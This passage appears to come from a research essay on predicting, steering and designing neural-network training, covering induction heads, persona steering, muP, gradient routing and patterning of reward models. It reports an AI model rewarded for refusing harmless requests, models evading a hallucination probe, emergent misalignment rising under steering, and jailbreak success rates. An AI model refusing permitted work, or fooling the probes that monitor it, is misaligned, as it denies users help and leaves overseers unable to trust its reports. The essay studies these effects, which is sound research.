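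The experiment shows that pronouns in late training text affect measured bias, but it doesn't show what the models learned from them. A model that had come to prefer "she" for every job would pick the stereotyped pronoun for nurses but not for carpenters, and would score 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of stereotypically female and male jobs. A fall towards 50 percent therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost its associations between jobs and gender, though the reversal in the largest model is harder to explain this way. The result is also weak evidence about the effect of making the same change early in training, since later data have more influence.

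### Suppressing a structure while it forms

To test whether a structure inside the network matters, a researcher has to act on the structure itself. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* with BERT models, in which some attention heads focus on grammatically connected words. When a model has to fill in "nests" in "the bird builds ugly nests", one head may attend to "builds" and another to "ugly". This structure appeared abruptly during a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 updates. Soon afterwards the models improved on BLiMP, which tests whether they prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair.

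The order of events suggests that the structure makes the grammatical ability possible. But when Chen and colleagues compared models with different seeds, those with more of the structure did not score higher. They therefore added a term to the loss:

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(i, j)

L₀ is the ordinary loss, the sum runs over pairs of grammatically connected words, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative one rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 updates. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks.

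| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 updates | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppression prevented the sudden improvement in grammar, but the suppressed models still scored 0.17 above chance (0.50) on BLiMP, compared with 0.24 above chance for normal training. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for grammatical abilities is therefore too strong, and they accept in their discussion that a model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these abilities. Promoting the structure did not raise the BLiMP score, which fits their suggestion that the structure only has to reach some threshold.

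The penalty may also have affected grammar by limiting the information the model uses. It discourages the model from attending to "builds" and "ugly" when it fills in "nests", and those words would be informative even if no head specialised in grammar. A run that penalised attention to the same number of randomly chosen words, or to equally informative ones, could help separate the effect of losing the structure from the effect of losing information.

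Chen and colleagues also varied when they lifted the penalty. Lifting it after 3,000 updates gave a slightly lower loss than normal training, but no significant gain on the other two tests. They chose this setting because it had the lowest test loss of several they tried, and its advantage was no longer significant after longer training. At about 6,000 updates, the suppressed models had their own drop in loss, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy. When they lifted the penalty well after that point, the grammatical structure no longer appeared in its usual burst. Lifting it in the middle of the drop produced the worst models on every measure. A sensible correction to a run may therefore do harm if a developer makes it at the wrong time.

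### A structure the network could do without

The same technique can show that a conspicuous structure is unnecessary. Saphra's example of class-selective neurons in image classifiers comes from such work. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a term to the loss that discouraged or encouraged selectivity. When they reduced selectivity in ResNet18, a standard image network, test accuracy on a set of small photographs rose by more than 2 percent. In ResNet20, trained on another image set, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2 percent. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network and dataset they tried.

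These figures are more mixed than the summary by Biderman and colleagues, who write that selective neurons damage performance. Removing nearly all the selectivity in ResNet20 did some harm. The result still shows that networks can classify well without highly selective neurons, but it doesn't explain why training produces them.

Ranadive and colleagues found part of the answer by measuring class selectivity throughout the training of a larger network, ResNet-50, in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, but in the earlier layers it fell again over the next three to five passes. They had expected it to level off after the rise, as accuracy does. The selectivity found in those layers of finished networks was therefore what remained of a much higher level. Selective neurons may still have had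 a role early in training, as the paper's title indicates.

### How a claim about induction heads narrowed

Induction heads have gone through more of these tests than any other structure in language models. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short window between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads formed. The timing led them to hypothesize that the heads cause most in-context learning. But they noted that models might instead be learning to combine layers in general at this point, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together.

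Their intervention made the heads easier to build. An attention head finds earlier tokens by comparing what it is looking for with a vector, called a key, that belongs to each token. Olsson and colleagues mixed each token's key with that of the token before it:

new keyⱼ = s keyⱼ + (1 − s) keyⱼ₋₁

where training sets s somewhere between 0 and 1. A head can now find a token by what preceded it, which normally requires another head in an earlier layer. If induction heads cause the rise, one-layer models should now show it too, and deeper models should show it sooner. Both predictions came true. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of lookup is enough to produce a large rise in the measure. It cannot show that the lookup accounts for most in-context learning in large models, and Olsson and colleagues themselves rated the evidence for those as weak.

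In-context learning can also disappear as training continues. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on artificial data that they could predict either from the context or from facts stored in their weights. The models first used the context and later switched to their weights, while the training loss kept falling. So even if induction heads explain how a model learns from context at one checkpoint, they may not explain what it does later. However, ordinary text may offer less of an alternative to using the context than this artificial data did.

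Some of the same researchers then investigated why the heads form so suddenly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer networks on handwritten characters. Each network saw two labelled characters, then one of the two classes again, and had to give its label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network could only succeed by using the context. For a long time it chose between the two labels it had just seen and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99 percent.

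The researchers' method, called clamping, holds chosen activations at set values from the start of training while the rest of the network learns. Clamping takes control of the suspected cause, which a penalty does not. To see what it can reveal, take an output that is the product of three numbers, abc, with the target 1. Following the slope of the squared error gives

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

If all three numbers start at 0.01, a grows at a rate of about 0.0001. Its growth speeds up only as b and c grow, so there is a plateau followed by a sudden rise, as in the deep linear network. If we fix b and c at 1, the equation becomes da/dt = 1 − a. The initial rate is then about 10,000 times higher, and the plateau disappears.

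Singh and colleagues applied this idea to the circuit one part at a time. When they supplied only the attention to the previous token, learning was still abrupt. Supplying everything the first layer contributes shortened the abrupt change from about 200,000 updates to 75,000. When they supplied all the parts that find the right earlier character, so that the network had to learn only how to copy its label, the loss fell smoothly. They concluded that three parts have to develop together: passing on information about the previous token, matching the current character with an earlier one, and copying the label.

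This decomposition also explained differences in timing. Increasing the number of character classes or the number of labels delayed the sudden change. With the other parts clamped, more classes slowed the matching but not the copying, and more labels did the reverse. However, the networks in this experiment had only attention layers, and nobody knows whether the same three parts determine the timing in a large language model.

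The experiment also exposed a weakness in the common test of removing a component from a finished network to see whether performance suffers. Singh and colleagues found that removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet that head alone reached 98 percent accuracy when they switched off all the others in its layer. Removing it had little effect because the remaining heads could do the same job. When they trained networks with only one head in the second layer, each of these heads learned the task, though more slowly.

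Yin and Steinhardt studied larger models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), using GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They distinguished induction heads from function vector heads, which represent the task that a set of examples illustrates, such as naming a country's capital. Function vector heads mattered more when a model had to work out a task from examples. Induction heads strongly affected the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used, but that measure was a poor guide to performance on such tasks.

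Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) also narrowed the claim in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. They found separate heads that copy whole words or concepts and are responsible for tasks such as translating single words. When they removed the heads that copy individual tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

Induction heads could still have been a necessary stage. Yin and Steinhardt found correlational evidence that some heads start as induction heads and later contribute to in-context learning in other ways. If so, removing induction heads from a finished model wouldn't show whether the model needed them earlier in training.

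Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, therefore intervened during training. They trained one billion-parameter model normally and another on the same data with a different loss, which ignored the error on the second token of any adjacent pair that had already occurred in the text. This removed most of the reward for copying, but it also excluded 31.7 percent of tokens from the loss. As a control, they trained a third model, ignoring the error on the same number of randomly chosen tokens. After 5,000 updates, the normal model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7 percent accuracy, the control with 93.5 percent, and the model with the reduced reward for copying with 13.3 percent.

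Şahin and colleagues then gave the models 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the examples, such as "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt". At the end of training, the normal model averaged 20.6 percent and the altered one 19.5 percent. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the researchers excluded those cases, the normal model scored 15.1 percent and the altered one 22.1 percent. Both models acquired this ability at about the same time, even though the altered one never went through the sudden change in which induction heads normally form.

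The suppression was incomplete. One head in the altered model still matched repeated tokens strongly, compared with 12 in the normal model, and some of the reward for copying survived in near-identical tokens, such as "National" with and without a space before it. A stricter version also ignored these tokens, which reduced copying further but lowered the ordinary scores. After the researchers excluded answers found in the examples, the two models differed significantly on 26 tasks, and the stricter model still did better on 16 of them. The main comparison used one seed, and two further seeds, run on different hardware and with different numerical precision, showed similar trends.

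Biderman and colleagues call this line of research a success story and suggest that repeated testing like this can make us confident in the link between induction heads and in-context learning. The later experiments support a smaller claim than the original. Induction heads are important for literal copying and for the loss difference that copying produces, but a model with few induction heads can still learn to infer many tasks from examples.

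### Steering a run away from a trait

Developers can also use persona vectors, the directions in a model's activations that forecast traits from fine-tuning data, to correct training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reference book on training methods, the final vector comes from the layer where adding it to the model's activations has the strongest effect. A developer can remove the training answers that the vector flags, or keep them and use the vector during fine-tuning instead.

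Surprisingly, this method, called preventative steering, adds the unwanted trait. Suppose the training data would be fitted best if the model's activations shifted by d in the direction of the trait. The developer adds c during training, and the weights learn a further shift w. Training brings the total w + c to d, so

w = d − c

After training he stops adding c, and only w remains. If d is 3, ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model a shift of 3. Adding 2 during training leaves a shift of 1, and adding 3 leaves none, because the steering already supplied the full shift. Steering away from the trait makes the learned shift larger. With c = −2, the weights learn a shift of 5, which remains when the steering stops.

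*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an example of this last case. When researchers steered a model away from a misaligned persona throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment rose from about 24 to about 51 percent. Steering equally hard in a random direction lowered the rate, so the disturbance alone did not cause the increase. In another experiment, researchers removed the persona direction from the activations at every step of a more limited kind of fine-tuning. Misalignment fell from 4.75 to 1.6 percent, and the model still learned the narrow coding skill in the data. Removing a random direction instead gave a rate of 4.4 percent.

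Real models have not matched the simple equation's other implication, that a developer can cancel a trait completely by choosing the right c. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three open models on data that taught them flattery or made-up facts. Without steering, the models then showed the trait at rates of 89 to 100 percent. The table gives the rates with the strongest steering tested. It also gives the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a test that tries to make models comply with harmful requests, first without steering and then with it.

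| Model and trait | Trait after steering | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, flattery | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen 7B, flattery | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen 14B, flattery | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Llama 8B, made-up facts | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen 7B, made-up facts | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen 14B, made-up facts | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering against made-up facts changed the models' willingness to comply with harmful requests far more than it changed their tendency to make up facts. Tang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on this data weakened the models' refusals and that steering mostly prevented this. That side effect was welcome, but with steering against flattery, the largest model's compliance with unsafe requests on another test, XSTest, rose from 42 to 59 percent.

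The usual check for loss of ability would not have revealed any of this. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering got stronger, and the answers stayed coherent. Each result comes from one run, so chance could explain the smaller differences, such as the rise from 8.2 to 11.9 percent, but it is very unlikely to explain the fall from 91.2 to 6.3 percent. None of the three conditions Tang and colleagues compared used a random vector, so we can't tell how much of that fall depends on the direction they chose.

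Like the forecasts, preventative steering works only for a trait that someone has named in advance. To correct a run in Biderman and colleagues' sense, a developer would have to notice the trait emerging, perhaps by measuring activations along the same direction at successive checkpoints. By then the model may already have partly learned the trait, and steering that only prevents further learning would not undo that.

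## Design: producing a specified property on purpose

To design a training run, a developer starts from the model she wants and works back to the data, objective and settings that should produce it. Preventative steering instead starts from training data she already has and a fault she expects it to cause. Biderman and colleagues consider design the hardest of the three abilities they describe, partly because a developer first has to know which behaviours are stable enough to aim at.

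A full case of design has four parts. The developer states the property before training, precisely enough that a trained model could fail to have it. "Prefers the longer of two equally good answers between 45 and 55 percent of the time" is precise enough, but "less biased" is not. She derives the procedure from some account of how training works, rather than trying a hundred procedures and keeping the best. She measures how often it works across seeds and model sizes. Even after ten successes in ten runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 69 percent. She also checks what else has changed, because a procedure can reach its target by damaging something nobody was measuring.

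### A learning rate that carries over to larger models

The clearest case of a procedure derived from theory is one for choosing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Developers usually find a good value by trying several, but this is too expensive for a very large model. They can't reuse a small model's value unchanged, because the best learning rate normally falls as the width (the number of units in a layer) increases.

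To see why, take a single unit in a hidden layer of width n. It receives n inputs from the layer below and computes

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose each input has a size of about 1. The starting weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√n, so the positive and negative terms mostly cancel and h has a size of about 1 at any width. Adam, the most common training algorithm for language models, divides each gradient by its own recent size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η. If a larger h would lower the loss, Adam raises the weights on positive inputs and lowers those on negative inputs. Each of the n terms then raises h, so the changes add up to about nη instead of cancelling.

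At a width of 256 and a learning rate of 0.01, nη is 2.56. At a width of 4,096, the same rate gives about 41, which would be much larger than the original value of h. Real changes are smaller because an update averages over many examples whose gradients differ, but the part of the update that the examples have in common still grows in proportion to the width.

The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, corrects for this growth. The theory behind it writes the learning rate as η = η₀ × widthᶜ and asks which exponent c keeps training well behaved as the width goes to infinity. For hidden layers trained with Adam, nη stays constant only if c is −1. A developer who found that 0.01 works best at width 256 should therefore use

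0.01 × 256/4,096 = 0.000625

at width 4,096. With an exponent of −0.5 she would use 0.0025, and each update would change h four times as much as in the small model. With −1.5 she would use about 0.00016, the change would be a quarter as large, and it would shrink towards zero in still wider models.

Other layers need different rules. The input weights, which receive the tokens, can keep their learning rate as the width grows, because the number of inputs to each unit stays the same. The output layer sums n hidden units, and an update changes all of them in the direction that improves the prediction, so its initial weights must shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

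According to Simon and colleagues, if a choice of exponents neither makes training explode nor leaves it trivial, the network's internal features at infinite width either stay frozen, as in the lazy regime, or keep changing, as under μP. Most tasks require a network to learn features, so μP is the right choice. A 2022 experiment by Greg Yang and colleagues also supports the prediction. The best learning rate for transformers fell with width under the standard settings but stayed nearly constant under μP.

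Sadhika Malladi and colleagues argued from theory in 2022 that, for Adam and similar algorithms, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. If the developer also made her batches four times larger, this rule would double the rate to 0.00125.

The theory doesn't supply η₀, so the developer still has to find the first 0.01 by trial on a small model. Simon and colleagues concede that the theory "does not fully account for its empirical effectiveness". Its proofs apply in the limit of infinite width, whereas the widths of real models are far smaller than the size of their datasets. Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate stops changing at a fairly small width. If it settled only at a width of a million, an experiment at 256 couldn't show which rate is best at 4,096. Later studies suggest that a few statistics of the network stabilise quickly as width grows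 and largely determine the best settings. This is evidence that the best rate settles early, but it doesn't yet fully explain why.

So μP comes close to a full case of design, but the property it produces is that a large model trains well. It gives the developer no control over what the model learns.

### Keeping knowledge out of a model

The most direct way to stop a model from knowing something is to remove it from the training text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) proposes this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, and argues that filtering the pretraining data builds in safeguards that resist tampering. This is plausible, because safety training at the end of development may teach a model to withhold knowledge that its weights still contain, in which case an attacker only has to undo the withholding. If the model has never read the material, the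 attacker has to teach it from scratch.

Even a good filter misses some forbidden documents and removes some harmless ones. Suppose that 100,000 of a billion documents deal with the forbidden topic. A filter that catches 99 percent of them misses 1,000. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it removes about 10 million harmless documents, probably on related subjects. The developer therefore has to test the model's knowledge of those subjects as well as the forbidden one. Filtering also can't stop a user from pasting the missing information into a prompt, and an attacker with enough text and computing power can still train the model on it.

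In gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer keeps the text but controls which part of the network learns from it. She labels passages on the topic, and the training software lets those passages update only one chosen part of the network. After training, she deletes that part.

A simple model shows how this could compensate for gaps in the labels. The network's knowledge of the topic is a + b, where b is stored in the part to be deleted, and training brings the total to d. Labelled passages update only b, while passages the developer missed update a and b equally. If she labels 90 percent of the passages, a grows one tenth as fast as b and ends up at d/11, so deleting b removes about 91 percent of what the network learned. If she instead filtered out the same 90 percent, the remaining passages could still bring the total to d, given enough of them.

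The separation is imperfect in real networks. General text also teaches a model things that bear on the topic, and the deleted part may hold knowledge that other tasks need. Biderman and colleagues mention data filtering and gradient routing as examples of safeguards that are more robust than repair after training. The main limitation of both methods for design is that the developer must be able to recognise the relevant passages.

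### Choosing between rules that fit the same data

Sometimes no particular passages in the training data are responsible for a property. In the parentheses experiment by Li and colleagues, some models learned to count parentheses and others learned to check their nesting, even though all were trained on the same data, and no single example was responsible. To produce one rule on purpose, a developer needs to know how the mix of ordinary examples affects which rule a model learns.

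Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, try to work this out from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weights compute the same function. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, gives the example of a unit that never becomes active. Its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the output, so the network has a range of equally good solutions. The theory measures this freedom with the learning coefficient λ. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^λ when ε gets smaller. A low λ means many settings of the weights work almost equally well.

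The theory treats learning as Bayesian inference, which gives every setting of the weights a probability in the light of the data. With n training examples, the most probable region is approximately the one with the lowest value of

F = nL + λ log n

where L is its loss. Suppose one solution has a loss that is lower by 0.01 but a λ that is higher by 10. The simpler solution wins until 0.01n equals 10 log n, at about 9,100 examples, and the more accurate one wins after that. If two solutions fit the data equally well, as counting and nesting do, only λ matters. Real training isn't Bayesian inference, and Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between them a hypothesis with some support.

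The data affect λ, so the developer can try to change λ by changing the data. Wang and Murfet use the susceptibility, which measures how much some property of the model would change if one training example were given more weight. They estimate it without retraining, from many slightly altered copies of a trained network. If the copies that do better on example x also tend to have a lower value of the property, giving x more weight should lower that value.

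Patterning runs this calculation backwards. The developer specifies the changes she wants, and the mathematics (a pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities) gives the smallest change in the weighting of the examples that should produce them. Suppose there are three training examples with these susceptibilities:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
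| Property B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

She wants A to rise by 0.3. If she specifies only that, the smallest solution is to raise the weight of example 1 by 0.12 and of example 2 by 0.06. This changes A by 2 × 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.3, but it also raises B by 0.12. If she also requires B to stay the same, the solution is to raise examples 1 and 2 by 0.1 each and lower example 3 by 0.1. A still rises by 0.3, and the effects on B cancel. The method can therefore avoid side effects only on properties in the table.

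In a first experiment, Wang and Murfet applied this to induction heads in a language model with 3 million parameters. They used susceptibilities to identify tokens that continue a repeated sequence, then trained four new models at each of several weightings of those tokens. When the tokens had almost no weight, the heads did not form. With normal weighting, models usually had one induction head and sometimes two. With four times the weight, the heads formed sooner and there were often three. Anyone familiar with induction heads might have guessed these results, and Şahin and colleagues suppressed copying by choosing similar tokens directly, but patterning adds a way to find the tokens by measurement.

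The parentheses experiment is a harder test. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to identify two informative kinds of string. The first kind is properly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, such as "(())))". They predicted that adding more of these would raise λ for nesting and so push models towards counting. The second kind has nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but closing ones outnumber opening ones through most of the string. Adding more of these should raise λ for counting and push models towards nesting. Both rules reject all of these strings, so the added data gave no direct evidence for one rule over the other.

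They trained 100 models on each mix and tested them on strings where only nesting gives the right answer. Average accuracy was 31 percent with the original data. Adding the first kind of string lowered it to 0.4 percent, and all 100 models learned to count. Adding the second kind raised it to 49.7 percent. A developer could therefore have reliably produced counting this way, but one who wanted nesting would still have got wrong answers on about half the test strings, on average.

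The second result also came about unexpectedly. The added strings lowered λ for both rules, and more so for nesting, whereas the derivation had predicted that they would raise λ for counting. The relative change still favoured nesting, as intended, so the recipe was useful, but the derivation gave the wrong reason why it would work. Wang and Murfet suspect that the method's assumption of very small changes in the data had broken down.

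### Removing a style bias from a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a practical problem. Reward models, which supply the scores for reinforcement learning, tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. The researchers started with the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and about 74,500 preference pairs. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes answers rewritten in plainer or more elaborate styles. In its Easy comparisons the correct answer is more elaborate, in the Normal ones the styles match, and in the Hard ones the wrong answer is more elaborate.

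They aimed for a higher loss on Easy comparisons and a lower loss on Normal and Hard ones, calculated a weight for each training pair, and retrained. In a second version, they set separate targets for five subject areas, for fifteen losses instead of three. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds. The "harmless requests" are safety questions that a model should answer rather than refuse. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

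| | Original data | Three losses | Fifteen losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| Overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| Harmless requests, Easy | 96.3 | 52.2 | 94.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three losses, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard fell from 45 points to 17. The model relied much less on style, though it didn't get better overall at recognising correct answers. A cruder reweighting based only on length did far worse. It pushed accuracy on Hard above that on Easy and lowered the RewardBench 2 score much more.

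The collapse on harmless requests is the kind of side effect that the small table of susceptibilities illustrates. Wang and colleagues traced most of it to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. The calculation had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. For 27 percent of them, the weight was negative, so the researchers swapped the labels and training rewarded the refusal. In a good causal test of this diagnosis, they set the weights of all 2,112 pairs back to 1 and retrained. The loss shrank from 44 points to 13, and the gain on Hard comparisons remained.

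Setting fifteen targets prevented the collapse without any such repair. But the score on RewardBench 2, which was not among the targets, fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. This check slightly favours the method, because the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

The weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also improved other Gemma models' scores on Hard comparisons, by 16.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 at 27 billion. On a Llama model the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, so the recipe depends on something that the Gemma models share and the Llama model mostly lacks. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on a top-end graphics processor. SteerRM, a method that needs no training, gained 13.2 points on a different model.

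The theory accounts for only part of this success. The susceptibilities determined which pairs should count for more or less, but the researchers chose the targets and the strength of the change by trying several and comparing the results. The changes were also far larger than the theory assumes, with about 5 percent of the weights turning negative in the three-loss version. Wang and colleagues say that they found the direction useful at this strength empirically, and that this doesn't follow from the theory. A developer who uses μP also gets one number from theory and another from search, but μP's theory predicts how large a step to take when the width changes.

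Hoogland compares the long-term aim with materials science. In some areas, physicists can start with the optical or magnetic properties they want and work out which ingredients to combine, in what order, and at what temperature and pressure. Patterning also uses measured responses, but it doesn't yet provide reliable quantities.

### Choosing what to learn from each example

Patterning gives each example more or less weight, but one example can teach several things at once. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a model that trains on arithmetic written in pirate slang and gets better at arithmetic but also learns to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants developers to be able to keep the arithmetic and discard the slang, an approach it calls intentional design.

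The first step is to find out what an update would teach. Goodfire labels the features of a sparse autoencoder, then measures how far the gradient points along each feature's direction, weighted by how active the feature is. In the pirate example, this finds features for arithmetic and pirate speech, and also for encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". A person, or a language model with written principles, could then choose among them.

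Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient, the obvious second step, fails because the training data still reward pirate speech and the network learns another way to represent it. Goodfire says that other algorithms can select what a model learns, but doesn't explain them in the essay. It names patterning, gradient routing and preventative steering among its inspirations, and says that current techniques work for relatively simple behaviours.

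Its main example of a result is a reduction in hallucinations, or made-up statements. Goodfire trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to detect them, and used its outputs as rewards in reinforcement learning. A model trained this way could learn to change its activations so that the probe misses its false statements. Goodfire therefore ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which processes the text that the trained model writes. The copy's weights never change, so the trained model can only earn a better score by writing different text. It could still find wordings that the probe misclassifies. Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model itself. The essay doesn't report hallucination rates, the number of seeds or side effects, so it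 establishes less than the reward-model study does.

Goodfire also proposes measuring progress in interpretability by whether interpretability tools can make training produce the wanted result, because many existing benchmarks have no clear connection to anything people care about. An advantage of this test is that a false account of a model's internals can fail it. Such an account can also pass, however, as in the parentheses experiment, where models moved towards nesting although λ had not changed as predicted. A fairer score would count only the method's improvement over a version that uses random features or shuffled labels.

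Using the same tools to train a model and to inspect it creates another problem. If training has already pushed the model to satisfy a tool, a clean result from that tool is weaker evidence that the model is sound. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested keeping interpretability as a kind of test set, an independent check on the finished model. Goodfire suggests using faster tools, such as sparse autoencoders, during training and reserving slower, more thorough ones for testing, including AI agents that investigate a model's internals.

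This works only if the two sets of tools tend to miss different faults. If each set misses 10 percent of faults independently, only 1 percent get past both, but if they miss the same faults, the second set adds nothing. Goodfire acknowledges that its most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how independent the two sets can be. It also describes all solutions to the problem as hypothetical so far.

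### The share of women in pictures of a profession

Biderman and colleagues offer a test of design that sounds much simpler than any of this. Suppose a developer wants an image model, when asked for a person in some profession, to show women in the same proportion as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has measured for that profession. The test is to work out what share of the training images for that profession should show women.

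Using the target itself as the share doesn't work, because models can exaggerate imbalances in their data. For illustration, suppose training squares the odds:

r/(1 − r) = [q/(1 − q)]²

where q is the share of women in the training images and r their share in the model's output. If q is 30 percent, r is only about 16 percent. To get 30 percent in the output, the developer would need about 40 percent in the data. But if the true exponent were 1.5 instead of 2, the same data would give about 35 percent. She would have to know the exponent quite accurately, and there is no reason to expect one exponent for all professions.

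Melissa Hall and colleagues found in 2022 that classifiers exaggerate a bias mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the class, and that the effect varies with the model's capacity and overconfidence. If image generators behave similarly, the right mix of training images would depend on how recognisable a profession is and on the model's size. Later training stages may shift the rate again. Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that produces the desired result.

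A developer could train models on several mixes and plot r against q, but changing the pictures of welders may also affect the pictures of plumbers, so she can't treat each profession separately. In principle, patterning suits this problem because it can target many properties at once while holding others fixed. Published tests have used it to change the loss of reward models and the rules that small networks learn, but not yet to make a generator produce anything at a stated rate. Checking the result would be comparatively easy. To measure a rate near 30 percent to within three percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, she would need about 900 generated images per profession for each model she trained.

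## Whether the three abilities form an order and whether understanding requires them

The developer who wants a fixed share of women in pictures of welders could train twenty models on the same images with different seeds, measure each one, and keep the closest to her target. She would get what she wanted without having forecast the result of any run. This is awkward for Biderman and colleagues, who claim that the three abilities form an order. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

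1. Predicting requires a reliable way to forecast what a run will produce.
2. Intervening requires everything that predicting does, and also a view of the model as something that changes over time.
3. Designing requires everything that intervening does, and also knowledge of which behaviours are stable enough to aim at.
4. Therefore anyone who can design can also intervene, and anyone who can intervene can also predict.

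They also claim that understanding requires all three abilities, though they deny that the abilities are enough for it:

1. To understand training is to have a theory that explains why it produces the behaviours it does.
2. Something that neither predicts anything nor guides any intervention hardly counts as a theory.
3. Therefore predicting, intervening and designing are all necessary signs of understanding.

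The second argument has a gap even if we accept both premises. Premise 2 rules out only a theory that neither makes predictions nor guides interventions, so a theory that makes predictions but guides no interventions would pass. The premise also leaves out design.

### Choosing among finished runs

Suppose a recipe gives a model some property in 20 percent of runs, depending on the seed. If a developer trains twenty models, the probability that at least one has the property is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 98.8 percent. She can't forecast which runs will succeed, and she never changes a run while it is under way. She doesn't need to know the 20 percent rate either, because she can train one model after another until one passes her test, which takes five models on average.

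Biderman and colleagues' definition of designing requires only a procedure that "reliably produces" properties fixed in advance. The developer fixed the property in advance, and training twenty models and keeping one that passes works 98.8 percent of the time. The definition therefore doesn't exclude this procedure, even though one might call it search rather than design.

We could tighten the definition of designing to require that every run be likely to succeed. That excludes selection among seeds, but it still allows a recipe found by trying hundreds of configurations. If the recipe works in 95 runs out of 100, someone who knows this can predict that the next run will probably succeed, so designing does bring some ability to predict. But that person may still have no idea what a different recipe would do, or how to fix a run that has gone wrong.

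If we also require her to derive the recipe from an account of how training works, as we do for a full case of design, we exclude both kinds of search and restore the order. But design then includes understanding by definition, so a successful design can no longer serve as independent evidence of understanding.

Selection also has practical limits. The test may wrongly pass some models, and this matters more when the property is rare. If a test passes every model that has the property and 5 percent of those that don't, 83 percent of the passing models have the property when 20 percent of runs do, but only 17 percent when 1 percent of runs do. The developer also can't find a lucky seed on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Zhao and colleagues point out that the starting weights a seed produces at different model sizes aren't meaningfully related. It is better to change the training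 recipe so that she doesn't need a lucky seed. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with multiple-choice questions, the runs stopped splitting into groups once questions made up more than 20 percent of the training mix, and all 80 runs scored around or above chance.

The claim that intervening requires the ability to predict is easier to defend, because a developer who recognises where a run is heading has already made a forecast. But the claim fails for experiments that test causes. Şahin and colleagues did not have to know in advance whether a model with less reward for copying would still learn tasks from examples, because they trained one to find out.

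Lee and colleagues give another reason to put prediction first. In their example about gender in machine translation, a model may rely on gender directly or on a person's profession as a stand-in for it. Both accounts can hold up when researchers repeat their tests. Researchers can tell which account should guide a correction only by testing inputs for which the two predict different outputs. This requires predicting what happens when conditions change, so a forecast of how an undisturbed run will end would not help.

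### Pearl's ladder of causation

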